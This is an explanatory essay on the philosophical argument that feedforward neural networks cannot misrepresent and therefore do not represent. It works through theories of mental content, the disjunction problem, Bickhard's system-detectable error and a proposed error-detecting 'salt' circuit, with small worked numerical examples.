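# Do feedforward neural networks represent anything? The argument that pattern detectors cannot be wrong

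## What do philosophers mean by a representation, and why must it be able to be wrong?

In philosophy, a mental representation is an internal state that is about something, such as a belief that it is raining or a visual impression that a friend is across the street. Such a state can be accurate or inaccurate. The belief is false if the sky is clear, and the impression is wrong if the person is a stranger. Machine-learning researchers use "representation" for patterns of activity inside artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Whether the two uses refer to the same thing is disputed. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) argued in *What does it mean to represent?* that activity in feedforward networks, where signals pass once from input to output with no feedback connections, is not representation in the philosophical sense. On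 their view, a network that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old" has made no mistake from its own perspective.

### A network as a fixed function

A feedforward network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. One common activation function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

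Suppose the input is a photograph, stored as a brightness value for each pixel, and a unit in the first layer reads two neighbouring pixels with a weight of +1 on the left one and −1 on the right one. If the left pixel has brightness 0.9 and the right one 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.7, and the unit outputs 0.7. If the two pixels are swapped, the sum is −0.7, and the unit outputs 0. The unit is a tiny edge detector that switches on when the left pixel is brighter than the right one.

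A three-layer network for spotting horses might have thousands of such edge units in its first layer. Units in the second layer would combine edges and respond to shapes such as a leg or a mane, and a single unit in the third would combine the shapes into a score for "horse". Real networks are less tidy, but the picture is not invented. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reviews findings that early layers of trained image networks closely match edge detectors of the kind engineers design by hand, and that some later units become active together with things like wheels or grass. (Freiesleben doubts that single units store whole concepts.)

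The whole network is one mathematical function with other functions nested inside it. In the notation of the philosopher Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, cut down to three layers:

f(x) = ϑ₃(ϑ₂(ϑ₁(x; W₁); W₂); W₃)

Here x is the photograph, W₁ is the table of weights leading into the first layer, ϑ₁ is the operation that layer performs, and so on for the later layers. The weights are set by training. A program compares the network's outputs with the right answers for a stock of example images and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Error signals run backwards through the layers during training, but not afterwards, when the weights are fixed. The trained network always gives the same photograph the same score, and it keeps no trace of the previous photograph.

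### Information, usability and use

In machine learning, the outputs of any of these layers count as a representation of the photograph, and "representation learning" means finding good ones. People can use the term this way without having truth or falsity in mind. A philosopher who asks whether the network represents horses is asking about something that can be correct or incorrect, and usually distinguishes the representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, such as the firing of a nerve cell or a number in a computer's memory. The content is what the vehicle represents as being so, which determines how the world has to be for the state to be correct. Misrepresentation occurs when the vehicle is present but the world is not that way.

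In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sort uses of the word "representation" into three levels. They do not rank the levels, which they think serve different research projects.

At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something, meaning that the state depends statistically on it. This standard is low enough that any non-constant function of some data represents that data, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Every layer of the horse network also meets this standard.

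Level 2 requires information that a system could use, meaning that it bears on some goal, comes in a format that a later stage could read, or both. The retina's output contains enough information to determine whether a person is looking at a cat, but extracting the answer takes a great deal of further processing. Later visual areas put that information in a format from which a simple weighted sum of neural activity can extract the answer.

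At Level 3 the system must use the state. Baker and colleagues describe a subject who watches a field of moving dots and judges which way they drift overall. The subject's nervous system carries information about the direction of single dots, clusters and the whole field. All of it could be useful, but only some of it affects the judgement. Neuroscientists think a brain area called MT represents the direction of motion, partly because interfering with it changes a monkey's decisions on such tasks.

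The group polled visitors to its poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference. Some said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, and none said the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it fits a familiar pattern in which a researcher measures a correlation and means something stronger.

A representation at Level 1 cannot be wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. When the wearer reaches left for a cup that is on the right, it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. Yet the wearer's visual states depend on the scene just as closely as the other person's do, so they carry as much information about it, and at Level 1 there is no error. Similarly, people see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a face-sensitive region of the brain responds to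 outlets exactly as it does to faces. Then at Level 1 the region correctly represents "face or face-like object" in both cases.

The higher levels do allow for error, though each needs something extra. At Level 2, a scientist can suppose that the region's task is to identify other humans, in which case its response to the outlet is a failure. But the supposition comes from the scientist, and Baker and colleagues concede that Level 2 cannot settle a disagreement between scientists who describe the task differently. At Level 3, a scientist can trace a bad action, such as a hand closing on thin air, to the internal state that produced it, but that still may not fix the state's content. Biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain drives its strike at small dark moving things, yet there is still an argument over whether the activity there means "food" or "small moving object".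 A frog that snaps at a moving dot on a screen has made an error only if the activity means "food".

### Why smoke does not represent fire

The simplest theory of content equates it with information, so that a state represents whatever reliably accompanies or causes it. The usual objection is that smoke accompanies fire and is good evidence of it, but few people want to say that smoke represents fire in the way a thought about fire does.

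Philosophers distinguish natural from non-natural meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses the example of measles. If Colleen's spots mean measles in the natural sense, then Colleen has measles. If she is healthy and someone drew the spots on with a pen, the spots never meant measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles" has non-natural meaning, so it means the same thing whether or not she is ill, and it is false if she is well.

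Philosophers tie representation to error because the possibility of error distinguishes thoughts from natural signs. Natural meaning depends on what actually caused the sign, so smoke from a stage machine does not mean fire. But someone who sees that smoke and thinks "fire" still has a thought about fire, and that thought is false. The requirement applies to theories of representation rather than to each representation, since some thoughts, such as the thought that seven is a prime number, could not be false. A theory that leaves no room for error anywhere cannot account for the difference between thinking of fire and giving off smoke.

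Perhaps smoke fails to count as a representation only because it plays no role in a larger system. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya test this with a row of falling dominoes. The fall of the second tile indicates that the first has fallen, and it knocks over the third, so it carries information and has an effect. It would still be odd to say that the second tile represents the first one's fall to the third. The second tile's motion already explains why the third falls, and mentioning the first adds nothing. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya conclude that a representation has to be decoupled from what it represents, meaning that it can do its job when the thing is absent. They link decoupling to two abilities that philosophers commonly treat as marks of real representation. One is taking part in memory, imagination and prediction. The other is getting things wrong, as when a piece of rope sets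 off the representation of a snake. These demands are rather different, since a smoke alarm can go off without a fire when someone burns toast, but it has no memory or imagination.

### The horse and the cow at night

Fred Dretske's paper "Misrepresentation" (1986) and Jerry Fodor's books *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990) made the possibility of error the standard test for theories of content. The difficulty they address is called the disjunction problem because it involves contents of the form "this or that".

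Suppose a woman has an internal state, H, that switches on when she looks at horses. One night she looks at a cow in a dark field, and H switches on. We would naturally say that H means "horse" and that she has made a mistake. But on what Fodor called the crude causal theory, a state means whatever reliably causes it. Both horses and cows at night reliably cause H, so H means "horse or cow at night". The animal is a cow at night, so H is correct and she has made no mistake.

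Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, illustrates the argument with a cow that looks like a horse, then makes the general point that on the crude theory a symbol applies to anything able to cause it, so it can never be applied to the wrong thing. Any alleged error disappears once the description of the symbol's content is extended to cover the case.

The philosopher Cummins argues in the chapter *Covariance II* that although cows cause H only now and then, the link becomes reliable, as the theory requires, once we describe the circumstances in enough detail. This cow, at this distance and in this light, would set off H every time. Some errors are also regular, as when a person always mistakes shrews for mice.

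Another proposal is to count only what causes H in normal conditions. Cows do not cause H in good light and at close range, so they are not part of its content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor objected in 1984 that this does not explain why H means "horse" rather than "horse in good light". Even if H does mean "horse" in good light, the theory has not explained why it still means "horse" after dark, when the mistake happens.

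Some unwanted causes of H have nothing to do with bad light. Every horse that sets off H does so through an image on the retina, so "horse-shaped retinal image" is also a candidate for H's content, even in perfect light. Other thoughts can cause H too. Someone thinking about cows may start thinking about horses, and H then occurs with no horse in sight and no error. A theory of content has to exclude these causes as well, but it cannot do so by classing them as mistakes.

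Much the same problem arises for the three-layer network. Suppose its top unit gives a high score to a photograph of a cow at dusk that was not among its training images. The engineer counts this as an error because the photograph is labeled "cow", but that label is in the engineer's files, not in the network. The network is a function that gives high scores to some images and low scores to others, and this image gets a high one. If the top unit means "horse" rather than "horse or cow at dusk", something must give it that meaning.

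### Three proposals for fixing content

Defenders of causal or informational theories keep the idea that a state means what causes it, and look for a principled way to pick out the causes that count. In Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a state carries the information that something is so when the probability of its being so, given the state, is 1. Fodor proposed a different account, asymmetric dependence, in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Cows at night set off H only because they look like horses and horses set off H, so if horses stopped causing H, cows would stop too. The reverse does not hold, since the woman could learn to tell cows from horses in the dark and H would still respond to horses. H therefore means "horse", because its links with other things depend on its link with horses. Boghossian restates this in terms of possible worlds. There must be a possible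 world in which only horses cause H that is closer to the actual world than any in which other things cause H and horses do not.

Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents by appealing to what the state is for. A faulty doorbell may ring when nobody is there, and people still take the ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to tell them so. Feser (2010) explains that Dretske, in a 1986 paper, looked for functions that do not depend on human purposes, and suggested that biological needs supply them. His example was a marine bacterium with internal magnets. In northern waters the magnets steer it along the earth's magnetic field, down towards the oxygen-poor water it needs to survive, but a bar magnet held nearby can steer it up to its death. Most teleosemanticists understand a function as what something was selected for, by natural selection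 or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* adds, by some other natural process of selection. Whether training a network is such a process is a further question. In Ruth Millikan's version, what a signal means depends on its consumer, the creature or mechanism that acts on it. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with monkeys that run into the trees at one alarm call and look up at another. The first call means "leopard" and the second "eagle", because those are the circumstances in which the responses help the monkeys survive. On teleosemantic theories, H means "horse" if it was selected for responding to horses, and it misfires when it responds to the cow at night.

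Structural theories start from maps. The marks on a map stand for towns partly because the distances between the marks mirror the distances between the towns, and a map that puts two villages in the wrong order is wrong about them. In the same way, a set of internal states might represent a set of things because the relations among the states match the relations among the things. Baker and colleagues note that philosophers call such a format "iconic", and that machine learning researchers call a closely related property "equivariance". On this approach, H would get its content from its place in a larger arrangement of states, close to the state for donkeys, say, and far from the state for fish. The cow at night would put the woman in a state at the wrong place in that arrangement. Resemblance may need help from one of the other two approaches. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's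 example, a photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera.

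## What exactly is the argument that a wrinkle detector cannot be mistaken?

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya reject both causal and teleological theories of content, which they think neuroscientists and engineers often take for granted. They propose instead that a representation is a system's guess about something it cannot fully observe, and that the system itself must be able to find out that the guess was wrong. Feedforward networks, they argue, make no such guesses. Their reasoning can be reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion:

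1. A state represents something only if it is supposed to indicate that thing even when something else caused the state.
2. Evolutionary or training history cannot supply this "supposed to", because the history lies outside the system and does no causal work in it.
3. The system must therefore supply it, by assuming hidden properties whose absence it could discover.
4. A feedforward network only responds to patterns, and a pattern is either in the input or not.

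Conclusion: a feedforward network cannot misrepresent anything from its own perspective, so it does not represent anything.

### Dominoes, a rope and a snake

The falling dominoes show why premise 1 requires more than a causal link. Suppose somebody knocks over the second domino while the first is still standing. The second has fallen without its usual cause, but nobody would say it has wrongly reported the fall of the first, because it was never supposed to report anything. Nerve cells also trigger one another in sequence, and a complete list of which cell triggered which would not include a standard by which any of them could be wrong.

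The case of a walker who takes a rope for a snake is different, because here we do want to speak of a mistake. She sees the coiled rope on the path, it triggers the state that snakes usually cause in her, and she jumps. A purely causal theory has the same trouble here as with the cow at night. We call it a mistake because we think the state is supposed to indicate snakes, whatever caused it this time. Premise 1 states that idea in general form but does not explain why a state is supposed to indicate anything.

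### Why history is not allowed to settle it

The teleosemantic answer is that the state is for indicating snakes, because states of this kind helped the walker's ancestors survive by making them jump away from snakes. The corresponding answer for a network would be that a certain unit is for indicating old faces, because training adjusted the network's weights until the unit responded to them.

Premise 2 rules out both answers. The reasoning behind it comes from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, whose work Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya cite. In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2009) borrows a thought experiment from Millikan in which a lion springs into existence in the corner of a room, identical molecule by molecule to a lion in the zoo. According to selection theories, the zoo lion's kidneys have the function of filtering blood because ancestral kidneys were selected for filtering blood.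 The new lion has no ancestors, so on these theories its kidneys have no function, even though they filter its blood just as well. Whether an organ has a function in this sense makes no difference to what the animal does, so Bickhard concludes that such functions are epiphenomenal, meaning they have no effects.

His other case, which needs no miracle, is an organ that does something useful for the first time in its evolution. Selection has not yet had time to act on this, so on these theories the organ does not yet have the function of doing it. But the organism already benefits, and selection could not have favoured the organ without that benefit.

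Bickhard makes the same complaint against theories that appeal to learning, which are closer to the case of a trained network. Dretske held in a 1988 book that learning recruits an internal state to cause a movement because of what the state indicates about the world. Bickhard objects that the correlation between the state and the world cannot be what moves the animal. The animal has access to its internal state but not to the correlation, which could be known only by an observer who can see both the animal and its surroundings.

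The lion example also applies to neural networks. Two networks could have exactly the same weights even if engineers trained one on photographs of faces and the other got its weights by chance from a random number generator. They would give the same output for every photograph, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them run. But if training supplies the standard of correctness, only the trained network can be wrong about a face.

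This is good evidence that a network's past affects it only through the weights. Premise 2 also requires that a standard apply to a system only if it has causal effects inside that system. A driver who has never read the rules can still fail a driving test, even though the rules have no effect inside her. But someone else applies that standard, and Bickhard, like Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, is looking for one that belongs to the system.

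### What the system has to assume

If the standard must come from inside the system, the system must in some way take the world to be one way rather than another. Under Premise 3, it must also be able to discover that the world is not that way. Bickhard calls this system-detectable error and holds that any satisfactory theory of representation must account for it.

The walker meets the condition. When she takes the rope for a snake, she assumes more than she can see, and she can check what she assumes. She expects the thing to have a head at one end and to move if she prods it. If she prods it with a stick and it lies limp, she finds out for herself that she was wrong.

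Going beyond the evidence is different from being able to check, though this example involves both. Someone may form an opinion about the colour of a particular dinosaur and never have a way to test it. "Could discover" in premise 3 must therefore include discoveries that are possible only in principle, or the premise will exclude many ordinary human thoughts.

### The face network and the painted wrinkles

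Researchers often say that a unit in a network "encodes" age. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes one such network, trained on 2,100 photographs of faces, and compares its units with 159 nerve cells in a face-sensitive area of the macaque brain. The network is a β-VAE (beta-variational autoencoder). Its encoder compresses a photograph into a short list of numbers, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the photograph from that list. A training penalty with strength β pushes the numbers to vary independently of one another. Training uses no labels such as "old" or "young".

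To find out what a unit had learned, the researchers varied it from −3 to 3 while holding the other units fixed, and looked at the faces the decoder produced. Depending on the unit, the hairstyle, age or smile might change. They then asked 300 people to choose a label for each unit from 17 options, including "none of the above". On average, 32.1% of the raters agreed on a label, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5% across the 11 units.

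The units track features that people can recognise, and many matched single nerve cells well. But the raters supplied the word "age" after looking at a row of pictures, and nothing in the procedure shows that the network distinguishes being old from looking old.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya illustrate this difference with a young face that has wrinkles painted on it. A network trained to sort faces by age classifies it as "old". In a simplified version of such a network, suppose a unit receives two numbers from the layer below, one for lines on the forehead and one for lines around the eyes. It doubles the first, adds the second, subtracts 1.5, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative.

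| Face | Forehead lines | Eye lines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Young | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Young, with painted wrinkles | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The unit switches on when a picture contains enough lines, and the painted lines in the last row are enough. An engineer who has labelled the output "old" will call that response an error. But if the unit stands for anything, it might as well stand for "wrinkled-looking", and then it is right about all three faces.

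Good make-up fools people too, but a person who takes the face for an old one also assumes that its owner was born a long time ago and that the lines will not come off on a towel. If the lines do come off, that conflicts with the person's earlier judgement. If the network gets a second photograph, taken after the face has been washed, its output drops from 1.1 to 0. Nothing inside the network registers a conflict between the two outputs, because it has kept no trace of the first photograph and neither output came with an expectation about the other.

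This is Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's argument for premise 4. It does not depend on the network being simple or performing badly. A network with a billion weights might respond to a very subtle pattern that separates painted wrinkles from real ones in almost every photograph. By their reasoning, it would be a better pattern detector, but it would still not assume anything that could turn out to be false.

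### Two coloured balls

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya use an example with two coloured balls to argue that some Bayesian systems are open to the same objection as the wrinkle detector. A Bayesian system starts with probabilities for hypotheses about what is causing its data, and revises them as data come in. Such systems seem an obvious way to avoid the objection because the causes are called latent variables, which suggests that the system is guessing about something hidden.

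It helps to put numbers on a simple case. A camera points at either a red ball or a blue one, and the system gives each a probability of 0.5 before it looks. A red ball produces a reddish reading 90% of the time, and a blue ball does so 10% of the time, perhaps because of odd lighting. The system gets one reading, and it is reddish. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the ball is red is then

P(red | reddish) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

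The system now holds a number, 0.9, that an engineer would describe as its confidence that the ball is red. But inside the system, "red ball" amounts only to a tendency to produce reddish readings, and the system has already received the reading. The hypothesis has no further consequences that could turn out false. If the ball is blue, the system cannot detect the error, and its 0.9 is only a more elaborate response to a reddish input.

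The case changes if the system also assumes that red balls are heavy and blue balls are light, and has an arm to lift them. Then "red ball" commits it to a claim about weight, which the camera has not shown. A system that can only look again is an intermediate case. A bluish second reading would bring the probability back down to 0.5, which is at least a little like discovering a mistake, although the second reading is the same kind of evidence as the first. So the objection applies to some Bayesian systems and not others, depending on whether the hidden cause has properties beyond the data that suggested it.

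### Salt as a set of patterns

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya propose a small circuit that does make assumptions and can detect when they are wrong. In their example, which is salt, the circuit has a set of patterns that each pair a condition with a result. Tasting goes with salty, and looking goes with white. The circuit has no picture or definition of salt.

They call these patterns conditional, because the result should appear only when its condition holds. For example, nobody tastes the salt in a closed cupboard, but that is not evidence that it isn't salt. They also call the patterns bistable, meaning that they settle into one of two states. Together, the patterns define what they call a latent structure, something in the world that the system cannot observe all at once and has to infer.

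When the input matches patterns in the set, the system accepts the hypothesis that salt is there. It then treats the substance as having all the properties in the set, including those it has not checked. It drops the hypothesis when the input violates those patterns. Until then, the hypothesis can stay active without the input that first prompted it, so it can be decoupled from that input in a way the dominoes could not.

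Two kinds of error unit detect mismatches. One switches on when something the hypothesis predicts is missing. The other switches on when something is present that the hypothesis does not predict, such as a salty taste if the hypothesis is plain water.

Suppose there is a bowl of white grains on the table, and they are not salt:

1. The system looks at the bowl. The units for "looking" and "white" are both on, which matches one of the patterns for salt, and the "salt" unit switches on.
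2. The "salt" unit now carries an expectation about taste. The unit for "salty" is off, but so is the unit for "tasting", so there is no error yet.
3. The system tastes the grains. "Tasting" switches on and "salty" stays off.
4. The error unit for a missing result switches on, because "salt" and "tasting" are both on and the predicted taste has not come.
5. The error counts against the hypothesis, and the "salt" unit switches off. The system is free to try another structure that also looks white, such as sugar.

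Between the first step and the fourth, the system was wrong about the grains, and it detected the error by tasting them, without an engineer comparing its output with a label. It could do this because, in the second step, activity in the "salt" unit changed what the system expected to taste. A feedforward classifier could have a unit that switches on for white grains, and engineers could label it "salt", but that unit would only send its signal onward to the output, and no signal would come back to be compared with the next mouthful.

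The error units are useful even when nobody has made a mistake. If you are about to eat food that needs salt, one of them could signal that salt is required and missing, so that you fetch some. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya think this kind of planning is the practical reason to infer hidden structures. A system that has the idea of salt can act on properties it is not currently sensing, and does so more compactly than one that stores a separate response for every combination of sights and tastes.

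The salt circuit can be wrong about more things than the wrinkle detector can, but it is not obvious that it can be wrong about salt in particular. Potassium chloride, which shops sell as a salt substitute, is also white and tastes salty, if a little bitter. A system whose idea of salt consists of those two patterns would accept it and never encounter an error. We might say the system had mistaken potassium chloride for salt, but on the proposal's terms the structure is whatever satisfies the patterns, so from the system's perspective there was no mistake. Adding more patterns, such as one for bitterness, would help, but for any finite set, something other than salt could satisfy them all.

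### An opinion paper with one simulation

The paper appeared in June 2022 in Seeds of Science, a journal for speculative and non-traditional scientific writing. The journal's one criterion is whether an article contains original ideas that could advance science. A network of volunteers, whom the journal calls gardeners, peer-reviews articles by voting and commenting on them. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya describe their piece as a brief opinion paper and illustrate the proposal with a simulation of a simple neural network model.

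The simulation shows that one can build a circuit of this kind and that it behaves as described. As the paper says, this supports the claim that the proposal can be implemented. It does not support premise 4, which is about what other networks cannot do. A circuit with error units can find its own mistakes, but this does not show that a network without them has no assumptions to be mistaken about. The study did not train a large feedforward network and search it for such assumptions.

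Premise 4 also combines two claims. It is true by construction that a feedforward network's output depends only on the present input once its weights are fixed. But it does not follow, without further argument, that the output is only about what is in that input. For example, a doctor's diagnosis may depend entirely on an X-ray and still be about a bone.

The step from premise 2 to premise 3 is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete the list of options is. The list includes causes and history but leaves out Fodor's asymmetric dependence and the structural theories that start from maps, which would each need a separate refutation. Bickhard does argue against both, so the gap is smaller for a reader who accepts his arguments.

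The last step, from "cannot misrepresent from its own perspective" to "does not represent", depends on how much premise 3 already includes in the meaning of "represent". Someone who thinks a state can be wrong even if the system in that state has no way of knowing will accept that the wrinkle detector never detects an error of its own, but will deny that this settles whether it represents anything.

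Despite their conclusion about feedforward networks, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya credit deep learning with effective ways of learning hierarchies of increasingly complex structures, and Bayesian methods with sophisticated reasoning about probabilities. In their view, a system that truly represents would combine the two and add mechanisms like the salt circuit's. They also conjecture that the wiring across the layers of the neocortex, where signals travel up, down and sideways, might do this in the brain, and they hope their proposal will help to test that idea.

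Their advice to neuroscientists is easier to use right away. A tuning curve, which plots how strongly a cell responds to different stimuli, is not enough to show that the cell represents anything. They want experiments to test whether the activity can occur without its usual stimulus, as in planning or imagination, and whether it can trigger an error signal when it does not match the world. Both tests could in principle be run on artificial networks too.

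### Where critics get off

Many scientists would object to premise 1, because they use "representation" for states that carry information, whether or not those states are supposed to indicate anything. This is the Level 1 usage that Baker and colleagues describe, and it may be common. Favela and Machery, in *Reply to Ben Baker*, report that the neuroscientists and psychologists they studied were "unwilling to assign misrepresentation" to brain activity. Baker's explanation is that these researchers prefer causal descriptions of the brain and may not think or care much about content. If he is right, they are talking about causes rather than content more than they are denying the premise.

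Teleosemanticists such as Millikan and Papineau accept premise 1 and deny premise 2. Those who extend their idea to machines substitute a history of training for a history of selection.

Some people who study the insides of trained networks reject premise 3. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts a pattern of activity as a representation if it carries information about something, the network uses it, and it could misrepresent that thing. The network doesn't have to be able to notice the error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also requires that misrepresentation be possible, and considers a network that has to judge whether two things are the same. If two different things put the network into the state it normally enters for matching pairs, whether that is an error depends on what the network needs in order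 to function correctly, not on whether the network can notice it. *Representation biases* (2025) uses a standard that doesn't mention error, under which activity represents something if researchers can consistently decode the expected information from it and if changing the activity changes the system's behaviour in the expected way.

Finally, someone could accept the first three premises and deny premise 4 by arguing that a network may well make assumptions about things its input does not show. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes this view of language models, suggesting that they may form hypotheses about parts of the world they cannot directly observe.

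## Must a system be able to detect its own errors in order to represent?

Under premise 3 of the wrinkle argument, a system can represent something only if it can discover that it was wrong. But people are often wrong and never find out, and nobody concludes that they had no beliefs. So the argument needs a reason why a mistake the network cannot notice is not the network's own.

### Macbeth and the frog

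Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality* (2024), quote a 1992 passage in which Fodor compares Macbeth with a frog. The frog snaps at small metal pellets as well as flies, and Macbeth sees a dagger that does not exist. Fodor argues that Macbeth is "in a position to recover" from his mistake, whereas the frog has no way of telling flies from pellets. In Shakespeare's play, Macbeth tries to grasp the dagger and finds nothing there.

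As Bielecka and Miłkowski read him, Fodor treated the ability to notice an error as evidence about content. Macbeth can tell real daggers from apparent ones, which is a reason to think he has a mental state that means "dagger" rather than "dagger or dagger appearance". If the frog has no way to tell flies from pellets, there is less reason to think any of its states means "fly".

Fodor did not take the idea much further, and he offered it as evidence of representation, not as a requirement. Wincing is good evidence of pain, but people can be in pain without wincing. Bickhard, by contrast, requires that a system be able to detect its own errors in order to represent.

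### An action that fails

Bickhard's theory, which he calls interactivism, starts from the problem of choosing what to do next. Suppose a frog sees a fly within reach and also the shadow of a hawk. It can eat the fly or jump into the water. To choose, it needs internal states that indicate which actions are possible now and what each would lead to. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard argues that these states are the basic form of representation and that all other forms derive from them.

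The theory would go in a circle if the frog had to represent a fly in its stomach in order to expect one there. Bickhard avoids this by making the expected outcome an internal state of the frog. He borrows the idea of a pointer from computing, where it means a stored address that leads a program to another piece of the program. One pointer in the frog picks out the routine for flicking the tongue, and another picks out the internal state in which that routine should end. Neither contains a description of a fly. The process then runs as follows:

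1. The sight of something small and moving sets the pointer to the tongue-flicking routine, together with the pointer to its expected end state.
2. The frog selects that routine over the others because of the end state, and runs it.
3. The routine ends, either in the expected state or in a different one.
4. If it ends in a different one, that is a fact about the frog's own workings, and it can change what the frog does next.

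The indication in step 1 can hold only if there is something in front of the frog that it can catch with its tongue and swallow. Nothing in the frog states these conditions explicitly, but flicking the tongue presupposes them, and Bickhard counts them as implicitly represented. When the flick fails, at least one of the conditions was false, and the frog can detect the failure without an outside observer.

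Bickhard extends the account to objects with the example of a child's toy block. The child can look at the block, turn it over, throw it or chew it, and each of these indicates that the others are possible. This web of possibilities stays the same when the child carries the block across the room or puts it in the toy box, but not when someone burns it. Following the psychologist Jean Piaget, Bickhard proposes that having such a stable web is the most primitive way of representing an object. The salt circuit's linked patterns of looking and tasting form a similar but simpler web.

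The theory does allow the frog to be wrong. If the fly dodges, the tongue comes back empty and the expected state does not follow. But if the frog catches a pellet and swallows it as easily as a fly, the expected state does follow, so by Bickhard's criterion the indication was true. The indication was about something the frog could catch and swallow, which includes the pellet. The frog can therefore misrepresent its surroundings without ever misrepresenting a pellet as a fly, much as the salt circuit could accept potassium chloride indefinitely.

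A longer chain of expectations would help. Pellets do not nourish, so if a frog expected to be less hungry after eating, that expectation would eventually fail. Even then, the failure would show only that something the frog had taken for granted was false. The frog could have been wrong about what it caught, or it could have caught too little.

### Wrong for whom?

Bickhard requires the standard of correctness to belong to the system itself. He argues that if a system cannot detect that a state is wrong, it cannot detect that the state is right either, so the state is neither true nor false for that system, whatever an observer may say about it.

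He rejects the main rival theories on this ground. To find an error by Dretske's or Millikan's standard, the frog would have to compare the history behind its state with whatever has just triggered it, and a frog knows nothing about its evolutionary history. Fodor's asymmetric dependence would require the frog to know which of its responses depend on which others. Either comparison would also require the frog to know already what was in front of it, which is what the state was meant to establish.

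Bickhard has a further objection to asymmetric dependence. The elimination argument in the wrinkle paper requires such an objection but does not include one. A transmitter molecule docks on a receptor in a cell's surface and sets off useful activity inside. A poison that mimics the transmitter sets off the same activity by docking on the same receptor. The poison can do this only because the transmitter can, and the reverse does not hold, so the dependence is asymmetric in the way Fodor requires. Yet Bickhard sees no representation here. The poison disrupts the cell's functioning, and he thinks it adds nothing to say that the cell has mistaken one molecule for another. This objection will not persuade a reader who is willing to say that the cell was fooled.

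The objection to Dretske and Millikan is less damaging than it looks, because their theories are about what makes a state wrong and do not require the frog to detect the error. Similarly, a banknote is counterfeit because of who printed it, even if the person carrying it cannot tell. Bickhard could answer that the note is counterfeit for the central bank, and that he is asking whether the state is wrong for the frog. But he would then be repeating his requirement that a system be able to detect its own errors, without giving anyone who doubts it a new reason to accept it.

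Bickhard's argument from learning does offer a new reason to think that representing requires detecting one's own errors. A creature that learns from its errors changes because of them, so something inside it must respond to them. Likewise, a creature that pursues a goal by correcting its course must register when it is off course. Bickhard concludes that if a system seems to learn but cannot detect error, its representations must have been there from the start or have come from a designer.

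Bickhard also uses the argument against an old form of scepticism, which holds that we can never detect errors in our representations because we can check them only against other representations. He replies that if such errors were undetectable, no animal or machine could learn to represent anything.

This is a good argument that learners need to detect errors, but it does not follow that only learners represent. A man with the fixed delusion that his wife is an impostor explains away all the evidence against it, and perhaps nothing could make him see that he is wrong. His belief is still false, and it is false by his own understanding of who his wife is. Bickhard might reply that the man can detect plenty of other errors, and that the requirement concerns what the system can do in general. That is reasonable, but he would then have to give up the idea that a particular state gets its content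 from the possibility of discovering that that state is wrong.

### Checking one source against another

Bickhard's way of detecting errors depends on acting. Gładziejewski (2015) takes a critical look at theories of this kind, which make guiding action part of what it is to be a representation. His own account keeps action guidance but makes it one condition among four. The conditions are easiest to see in the case of a woman who uses a street map:

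- Structural resemblance: the layout of the lines on the map mirrors the layout of the streets.
- Action guidance: she turns left because of what is on the map.
- Decouplability: she can plan the route at her kitchen table, with none of the streets in view.
- Error detection: if she comes to a wall where the map has a street, she can tell that something is wrong with the map or with her reading of it.

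An internal state that meets all four conditions does for a brain or a machine what the map does for her. A feedforward classifier seems to fail at least the last one. But Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, point out that criteria for structural representation are meant to be sufficient for representing, not necessary. A state that fails them may represent in some other way, so failing them does not show that a network has no representations. Facchin instead argues that some plain detectors satisfy even Gładziejewski's demanding account. If he is right, adding an error-detection condition does not separate maps from detectors, and the wrinkle argument relies on that condition to draw a very similar distinction.

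Bielecka and Miłkowski look for error detection in consistency checks, which need not involve bodily action. Their 2020 chapter, *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, connects this with the objection that content plays no part in explaining behaviour. If a mechanism in the system checks its states for coherence, whether those states are true or false can affect what the system does. The content then helps explain the behaviour and isn't just a label an observer has added.

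In the later paper, Bielecka and Miłkowski illustrate the idea with the governor that James Watt used on steam engines. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. As it speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The position of the arms carries information about the engine's speed and helps to control it. Bielecka and Miłkowski deny that it represents the speed, because the governor cannot respond to the accuracy of its measurement. If a stiff joint holds the arms too low, the valve stays too far open, and no part of the governor responds to the mismatch between the arms' position and the engine's speed.

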